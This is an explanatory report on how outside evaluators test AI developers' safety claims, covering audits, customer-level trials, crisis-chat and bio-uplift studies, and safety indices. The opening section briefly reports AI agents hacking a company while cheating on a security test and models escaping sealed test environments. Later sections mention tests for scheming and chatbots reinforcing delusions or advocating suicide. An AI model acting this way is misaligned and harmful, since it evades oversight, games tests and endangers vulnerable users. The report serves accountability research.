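# How universities and non-profit institutes test AI developers' safety claims

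## Safety claims and the outsiders who test them

Developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train large AI models. They sell access to their models and publish statements about the safety of each major one. These statements cover what the model can do in dangerous fields such as virology or hacking, which requests it refuses, whether it deceives people, and how much risk remains. A safety claim is a statement of this kind that evidence could support or undermine, so "we take safety seriously" does not qualify. An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or its claims.

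Developers run the main tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testing in December 2025 was voluntary and confined to a few developers, and that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organisations. Both have since promised to let evaluators work inside the company (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House document that commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR,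 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Four kinds of claim

A capability claim has the form "the model cannot do X". Developers make such claims because of their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it had to determine whether a malicious actor could train the model further to reach the High capability level in biology or cyber under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company tried this training itself. A failed attempt supports the claim that the model cannot reach that level but does not prove it, because someone with more computing power or a better idea might still succeed.

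If the model can do X, the developer needs a safeguard claim instead, namely that the model refuses requests for X or a filter around it blocks them. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside testers in biology and cybersecurity try the model both with and without its safeguards. Comparing the two versions separates what the model can do from how well its safeguards work, because a refusal from the protected version doesn't show whether the unprotected model could have done the task.

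Behaviour claims concern what a model does when it has the choice, for example "the model does not deceive". In November 2026 OpenAI engaged the evaluator Apollo Research to test four claims, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Three are about behaviour or its causes: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring subversion out, and that models have not attempted it during use inside the company. The fourth, that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, is a safeguard claim because it concerns monitoring. It matters most if one of the other three is false.

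The broadest safety claim is that, "all things considered, the risk is low". It belongs in a risk report, in which a developer argues how much risk its models and practices pose. Anthropic published one in August 2026, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing its chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Narrower results on capability, safeguards and behaviour mostly appear in the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI also puts summaries of outside tests there. Brundage and colleagues complain that system cards often omit the method and sometimes the evaluator's name.

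These claims depend on one another. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual sequence. The company first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As models grow more capable, the safety argument therefore relies less on the claim that a model can't cause harm and more on the claim that the company would prevent it. The second claim is partly about the company's equipment and practices, which nobody can inspect by chatting with the model.

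### Evaluation, verification and audit

The White House signatories promised an "auditor or evaluator", but Brundage and colleagues distinguish auditing from evaluation, and both from verification. Evaluation measures or characterises a property, such as how often a model gives working help with a laboratory protocol. Verification establishes whether a particular claim is true; their example is a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. An audit systematically examines an organisation, including its records and technology, against its own claims or a standard. It includes both evaluation and verification and, by their definition, requires deep access to non-public information.

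Hardly anyone has audited a developer by that measure, and most of what newspapers call auditing is evaluation. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing of frontier AI (the most capable models), as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They did count a review by the non-profit METR among the first examples of the lowest of their four levels of audit. METR had reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

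The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessment by its function instead, and lists confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The evaluator may rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, usually choosing tests whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. This turns up mundane but important faults, such as a coding mistake or a score that changes sharply when a prompt is reworded. The evaluator may instead examine a test's design, asking, for example, whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. A third method is to follow the developer's whole written argument from evidence to conclusion, looking for errors such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Each method can miss problems. A design review misses bugs in the code, and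 a document review covers how the company meant its safeguards to work, which may not be how they work in practice.

Robustness means testing the same claim by other methods, of the evaluator's choosing. It includes adversarial testing, in which people attack the safeguards with the tricks that a malicious user would try. (Supplementation is extra expertise or extra hands for the developer's own testing. The Forum itself says that this has less to do with checking claims.)

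Faithfully rerunning a badly chosen test gives the same wrong answer, and only a different method has much chance of exposing a danger that the developer never thought to look for. But when the evaluator's method and the developer's give different results, it can be hard to tell which method is at fault. The Forum concedes that the field lacks the technical standards that would make such results comparable.

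Sometimes outsiders can only confirm a developer's work. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its hostile-training experiment on gpt-oss rather than repeat it, reasoning that few people beyond the big companies have the infrastructure to do so. The review lasted several weeks and changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest. That is a respectable outcome, but the reviewers were still judging an experiment that OpenAI had designed and run.

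### Why self-testing draws distrust

Part of the complaint is that a developer gains financially from releasing a model and loses ground to its rivals by waiting, yet also decides whether the model is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that the launch date holds. California's attorney general makes a similar accusation in a lawsuit against OpenAI, which has yet to be heard in court. He alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

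The rest of the complaint would stand even if nobody had money at stake. Members of a close team tend to keep their doubts to themselves and to explain away warnings together, a pattern that psychologists call groupthink. OpenAI more or less grants this when it says that it brings in outsiders to protect against blind spots and "self-confirmation". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told a Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Writing the tests may well matter more than grading them, because even an honest grader will pass a dangerous model if the test doesn't cover what makes it dangerous.

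The evidence that outside testers are useful is stronger than the evidence that insiders are biased. Brundage and colleagues point to American and British government testers who found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. For the harm that self-testing does, they rely more on other industries, with examples such as the Boeing 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns and Boeing was allowed to certify too much of its own work. The analogy is plausible, but it does not show how inaccurate any AI developer's results are. Several of the paper's authors also work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would presumably get more testing work if the paper's argument were accepted.

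Developers reply that the people who built a system know it best. The Frontier Model Forum stresses the "deep knowledge" of internal teams and says that outside assessment can complement their work but not replace it. Developers have a conflict of interest here, but the point is right, and the gpt-oss experiment is a decent example of it. It is still a weak argument against outside testing. A company can share much of what it knows by opening its documents and staff to an evaluator, although how much the evaluator can then establish depends on the level of access. The company has no comparable way to make its own employees independent.

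Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR how hard it is to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Independent testers face this problem as much as developers do.

### Who the evaluators are

University groups and non-profit institutes overlap, though their incentives differ. For example, Jacob Steinhardt is an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and also runs the non-profit Transluce, according to the MATS profile *Jacob Steinhardt*.

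Doctoral students need publications for their theses and junior academics need them to get jobs, so a finding they can't publish is of little use to them. This makes university groups open about their methods but bad at keeping secrets. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, evaluators may use their results in academic papers only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. A doctoral student who bases a thesis chapter on such an evaluation risks being refused permission to publish it.

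An institute can take the deal more easily. Its standing depends on its reports, which it can publish without waiting for a journal's referees. This speed is useful because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. An institute can also put full-time staff on one company's models for months, but it has to compete with the companies it tests to hire them. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limits METR's recruiting, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". Universities cannot match those salaries either, but they have students and colleagues in other disciplines. Academics rely largely on university salaries and research grants, while institutes rely mostly on donations.

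The bodies that matter most here, with their legal forms in late 2026:

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. METR says that it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models.
- Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, that is, covertly work against their developers' intentions. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.
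- Transluce is a non-profit research lab. Transluce builds tools for monitoring AI agents and examining the inner workings of models, and offers them to developers and governments as well as to other evaluators.
- SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, made the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the outside benchmarks that OpenAI used for GPT-5.
- Epoch AI is a tax-exempt American non-profit that studies the progress of AI and builds benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.
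- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit think tank that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. It promotes auditing and works on standards for it, but has no plans to carry out audits, as Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports.

Apollo is no longer a non-profit. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor, had raised money from investors and was setting up a separate team to build monitoring tools for AI coding agents. Its first intended customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. As a safeguard, it reserves board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. OpenAI's first four inside evaluators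 were two companies, Apollo and Goodfire (which analyses the internals of models), and two non-profits, METR and Transluce, although ITPro's headline calls all four "firms".

Government institutes answer to a state. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, and its work includes capabilities with national security implications, according to the OpenAI Foundation's profile of one of its advisers. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the center, under that earlier name, signed agreements with both companies in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, according to its *NAAIMES Best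 Practice Document* (2026). Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or move fast enough to do most of the auditing. They want private bodies to do the work while governments set minimum standards and supervise the auditors.

Commercial auditors sell assessments, often to the company they are assessing. Anthropic has engaged Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and pays it directly. Accenture was already Anthropic's partner in a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples from financial auditing of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

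## Tests that need no permission from the developer

Anyone who can open an account can test some of a developer's claims. A university group can buy access to a chatbot, ask it a few thousand questions and publish the answers without the company's approval. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who give evaluators access to non-public material can strongly influence what the evaluators examine, when they do it and what they publish. Evaluators who use ordinary customer accounts make those choices themselves, but they see only what a customer sees.

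### From a claim to a published test

The work starts from a sentence that the company has published. Axios' *Study* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its protections for users include "classifiers designed to recognize signs of crisis and surface support in real time". (A classifier, in this sense, is a program that watches a conversation for a particular kind of content.)

Nobody can test that sentence as it stands, because it describes what the classifiers are for. The evaluator has to turn it into a prediction that could fail. For example, the evaluator might predict that when a user writes that he is planning to kill himself, the reply will point him to a crisis line or another person in at least 99% of conversations. Almost everything contestable about the test comes from this step. The company never gave the 99% figure, and it may later say that it defines a "sign of crisis" differently.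 Evaluators can protect themselves by registering the prediction and the planned analysis before they collect any data. Registration also protects readers, because evaluators might otherwise try twenty measures and report only the most newsworthy one.

The evaluator then runs the test through either the consumer app or the API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The API makes it easy to send thousands of prompts, but it may behave differently from the app, which can have extra instructions and filters. A chatbot may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the evaluator repeats each one. If the prompts look like an attack, the company may close the evaluator's account.

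The evaluator needs a rule for scoring the answers and a baseline for comparison, such as a rival product, an older version or people working without AI. In a large test, another language model usually does most of the scoring, and people check a sample.

Before publishing, a careful evaluator sends the company the findings and the planned publication date. Computer security researchers do the same when they find a flaw in a program, so the maker has time to fix it but can't stop publication. The company may also spot a mistake in the test. The published report should include the prompts, dates and model versions another group would need to repeat the work, but leave out any prompts that readers could use to get round a safeguard.

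### Querying the product

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested programs offered in 2017 by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. The programs guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Microsoft's was included although Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. None of the companies gave accuracy figures on an existing test in their documentation, and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. So *Gender Shades* in effect tested what a buyer would assume, that a product on sale works about equally well on everyone.

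Gender Shades tested commercial programs that classify gender from photographs of faces. It used a new collection of photographs because existing collections contained too few people with darker skin. In the two it examined, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, and a program can fail badly on a small group without changing its average accuracy much. The new collection contained the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lay near the two ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers merged the six points into "lighter" and "darker" so that an error of one point would seldom matter.

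These are the shares of faces that each program misclassified:

| Program | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only its overall figure could have called its product about 90% accurate. To check whether better photographs from the European parliaments explained the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and the members had both lighter and darker skin. The pattern held there too. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no errors on anyone else. The test couldn't show the cause, though the researchers suspected that the training data had contained too few faces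 like these. The companies did not describe their training data, and customers cannot inspect it.

The follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), tested whether publicity had made any difference. In August 2018 the researchers ran the same photographs through the three programs again, and through programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named. All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates on darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate on darker women was 31.37% and Kairos' was 22.50%, roughly the same as the named companies' rates a year before.

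The comparison is probably good evidence that naming companies works, but it has two weaknesses. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's systems in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The named companies also knew what the next test would look like. They did not have the photographs, but the first paper described the collection well enough for a company to reassemble it, so some of the improvement may be specific to portraits of this kind.

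IBM repeated the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, where the follow-up measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only guesses to which its program assigned more than 99% confidence, while the outside researchers had counted every guess. Neither figure is false, but a customer who wants to know how often the program gets darker-skinned women wrong needs the higher one, which only the outside test provided.

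There is no single right way for a chatbot to respond to a distressed person, and a model that handles the first message well may go wrong at the thirtieth. Evaluators therefore often test chatbots with a simulated user, usually another language model that plays a person with a particular problem and keeps talking. In August 2026 Transluce published such a test, covering over 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users played people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce measured 14 behaviours.

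The newer models did much better when the crisis was obvious. Older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of the simulated chats, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, and today's chatbots almost never explicitly encourage suicide. The newer models did worse when the user framed the request as a task. Most were too willing to help with a farewell note or a story about the user's own suicide, even when the distress should have been apparent. Axios reports that replies increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour, with a model urging the user to seek support and also writing what the user had asked for.

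A model could satisfy the prediction about crisis lines above in 100 conversations out of 100 and still write the farewell note each time. The company's sentence about surfacing support would be true, but it would not mean that the user was safe. Transluce's researchers avoided this problem by scoring harmful and helpful behaviour separately.

Only part of the test could be done without the developers' permission. Anyone could have run the conversations, but OpenAI and Anthropic also scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns from them, which made the simulated users more lifelike. The companies did not share the chats, so Transluce had to trust that the patterns were accurate. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare each API with the consumer app. An evaluator with only an account can test both, but can't easily find out why they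 differ.

Other groups have tested models without such help. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five leading models with an invented delusional patient. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*, xAI's Grok advocated the patient's suicide, while Claude and the newer GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs and redirected him. At Stanford, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test called DelusionEval, which gives a model messages from real people's transcripts, together with the earlier conversation. Real transcripts are more convincing than invented ones, but people who share their chats after a bad experience are not typical users. The three methods have different weaknesses, so a finding is more trustworthy when more than one of them supports it. One such finding is that newer models have improved, at least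 OpenAI's. All three methods may miss failures that occur once in a million conversations.

### Randomised trials on people

Querying a model shows what it will write, but many safety claims are about what a person can do with that writing, such as whether a chatbot makes it easier for someone without training to produce a virus. Although models score well on written biology tests, a person can read a correct protocol and still contaminate the cultures. Researchers can test such claims directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without the chatbot, so that the two groups are otherwise the same on average.

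In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) compared how novices performed laboratory work with and without AI models. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day. The 76 in the control group could use the internet with all AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had four hours of training in using such models beforehand. Participants got goals, a full laboratory and a list of supplies that included things they didn't need, but no instructions on how to do the work.

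Five tasks together imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant finished the three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.

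Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, so people with chatbots did slightly worse in this sample. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The chatbots could therefore have cut a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half.

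With so few successes, a couple of participants could reverse the result. Had two more people in the AI group succeeded, the rates would have been 7.8% in that group and 6.6% in the control group, which would have looked like a small danger instead of a small benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and a separate panel of experts and practised forecasters expected 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

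The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. However, the researchers devised the pooled analysis only after they saw how few people had finished, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

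The paper doesn't establish whether chatbots are harmless, though people will quote 5.2% against 6.6% to argue that they are and 1.42 to argue that they aren't. Its most useful number is probably the upper limit of 2.62, which makes a tenfold uplift on a typical task look very unlikely for these people and these models.

The trial's main weakness is that its models dated from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. They point out that their participants may not have been good at getting the best from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The trial also fits this section imperfectly, because the models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous biology questions. It therefore tests a claim about capability, not the safeguards in the public product. The Frontier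 Model Forum, the developers' association, was among the funders and had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though funders had no authority over the design.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the trial with each new model, but judging by the paper's attendance figures, the trial took more than 22,000 hours of paid participants' time. A developer may also release several models before such a trial is published.

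Trials on computer work are cheaper and can use tasks that people would have done anyway. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had them list 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs. METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

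This matters for safety because some of the most consequential claims about AI, from both developers and their critics, are about how much it speeds up AI development. Much of the evidence for such claims consists of engineers' impressions of their own speed, and the sixteen experts in this study were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. The result applied to one kind of programmer, working on code they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. It did not show that AI slows programmers down in general, although people often cited it that way.

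METR began a second trial later in 2025, with newer tools and more programmers. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI presumably helps most with those tasks. Other trials will probably run into the same problem. For programmers from the first trial, METR estimated that AI now cut the time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, and the interval again included no effect. METR called the data unreliable, thought the true savings were likely to be larger, and began redesigning the experiment.

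METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, a method that can be used when people won't join a control group. At the median, they reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of this figure, and its own first trial is one of the stronger ones.

### Checking claims about research ability

Whether AI can do research unaided is a broader question than whether it can speed up programmers. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. The omission matters because forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on agents taking over AI research.

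Outsiders had two ways of testing an AI's research ability, and Kirgis and colleagues were satisfied with neither. One was to set tasks with a score that a computer can check, such as making a small model train faster. This is objective and cheap, but it doesn't test whether the AI can choose a question or notice that an approach has failed. The other was to submit AI-written papers to a scientific conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. But conference reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in the field, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A company can also submit dozens of papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

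Their alternative, which they call a shadow evaluation, starts with researchers who have finished a good paper but not yet made it public. An AI agent gets the paper's central question, but not the paper, and has several days to answer it. The researchers then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer because it isn't on the web, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

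They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, written partly by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt. The other, led from the University of Toronto, was about detecting when a model's input is unlike its training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models and separate credit for computing. All of this is available to a paying customer.

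The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was fine. The agents read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. They also proposed ideas close to the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments and settled for the ideas that were left. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but committed to a direction after five. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model access unspent.

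The grades are somewhat less trustworthy than blind ones would be, because the graders knew that a machine had written the paper and might well prefer their own approach, and three of them are co-authors of the study. But readers can check some of the faults without being experts. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, and one cited 16 works where the human paper cited 52. Kirgis and colleagues also published the expert reviews so that others could disagree with them. They gave the agents an extra day when the first deadline passed, and they repeated one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, where the model also failed in similar ways.

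The small number of runs is harder to dismiss, since there were only five, including two pilots, on two questions. Also, no one outside the companies knows how much of AI development depends on this kind of open-ended research. A company might speed up a great deal through engineering alone, which the agents could do. So the shadow evaluations don't contradict OpenAI's claim about the saved weeks, which may be accurate, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that the agents of mid-2026 could take over whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise on more papers with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

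Before the runs, the researchers asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. The test was worth running because it showed that people who study AI for a living had badly misjudged the agents' engineering.

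### What a customer cannot reach

All these tests begin after release, so researchers testing a model as customers cannot identify a danger before the public has access. Slow methods delay the findings further. Hong and colleagues, for example, published six months after their last session. Customers can also test a model only with its safeguards on, whereas the biology trial used models without classifiers.

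Developers also use their models inside the company, including some they never sell. Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise even when a model is never deployed to outsiders, for example from the way the company's systems and practices interact. An outsider can give an agent somebody else's research question, as the shadow evaluations did, but can't see what the agents at OpenAI are working on or whether anyone there reads their logs.

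A developer can change a public chatbot without telling anyone, by altering the model behind the name, the hidden instructions it receives with each conversation, or the filters around it. This makes it harder to catch errors by repeating an experiment, as scientists ordinarily do. Suppose one university reports in March that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20% of conversations, and another repeats the test in June and finds 2%. The first group may have made a mistake, or the company may have quietly fixed the problem, perhaps because of the first report. Nobody outside the company can tell which, so the second test doesn't show whether the March result was correct.

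The models available to participants can change during a long test. During the biology trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The researchers could record these dates because the releases were public, but they couldn't have done so for a change that no company announced.

Evaluators can take some precautions against changes to a model. Where the API offers a fixed, dated version, they can test that, although the app may be running something else. Keeping every transcript with its date lets others check the scoring even if the model has since changed. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They also want automated monitoring of how APIs behave from day to day. A university group can do a modest version of this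 by sending the same few hundred prompts every week. If the scores change sharply, the group knows that its earlier results may be out of date, but it still has to ask the company what changed.

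## Scoring companies against their published promises

Many safety claims are promises about how a company will act. A developer may promise to publish its test results, to protect employees who report a danger, or to stop training a model that becomes too dangerous. Several institutes judge such promises by collecting and grading the company's documents.

An institute first chooses indicators, which are specific practices to look for, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Its researchers then search safety frameworks, system cards, research papers and news reports for evidence of each practice. They may also send the company a questionnaire about what they couldn't find. Reviewers score the evidence, and the institute combines the scores into one grade or percentage. Outsiders can repeat most of this work without the company's consent, but they would need its consent to repeat a review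 of its confidential records.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Risk assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities and the access it gives to outside testers. Current harms combines scores on public safety benchmarks with the company's record on privacy, incidents and military work. The third domain is safety frameworks. Existential safety covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and accountability is mostly about whistleblowing. Information sharing ranges from publishing a chatbot's hidden instructions to lobbying on AI laws.

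The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions, some about its financial ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. The evidence then went to a panel of seven. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs the youth campaign group Encode.

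Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain that matched the reviewer's expertise. The institute turned the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each of the 37 indicators mattered. The domains count equally, although existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten.

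These are the grades of the four highest-ranked companies:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

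Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute appears to round the letter grades down, which makes small differences in score look large. OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+, and the institute mistakenly gives it a C+ in one place in the text.

In existential safety, no company got more than a D+, and six got an F. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three, which did better than the rest only because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. The results were similar in December 2025, when every company got a D or an F, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025). These grades partly reflect a scientific dispute. One reviewer objected to relying on the study of models' internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". A company that disagrees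 would get a low grade from that reviewer even if it kept all its promises.

The findings on testing depend less on such opinions. No company had run a trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing relates to internal use, and it said the outside tests finished only after a period of broad use within the company.

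### Safety frameworks against the standards of other industries

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to grade these but did not apply it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. All six of its authors did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management.

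The criteria come from an earlier paper that adapted risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation for AI. Under that approach, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks measurable signs that a model is approaching that limit, specifies in advance how well its safeguards must work once those signs appear, and stops if the safeguards fall short. Stelling and colleagues score each framework on each criterion from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100%, and mark down phrases such as "we may consider".

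Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The standard is deliberately harsh, since the older industries had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, so most of the frameworks could be much better if companies adopted what others already do.

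The companies mostly fail at the first step. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. Nearly all score zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and their plans for handling a model that escapes control consist mostly of research topics.

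All twelve also score zero on a promise that matters a great deal to evaluators, that they can write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic commits to an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind in one ranking and loses in another

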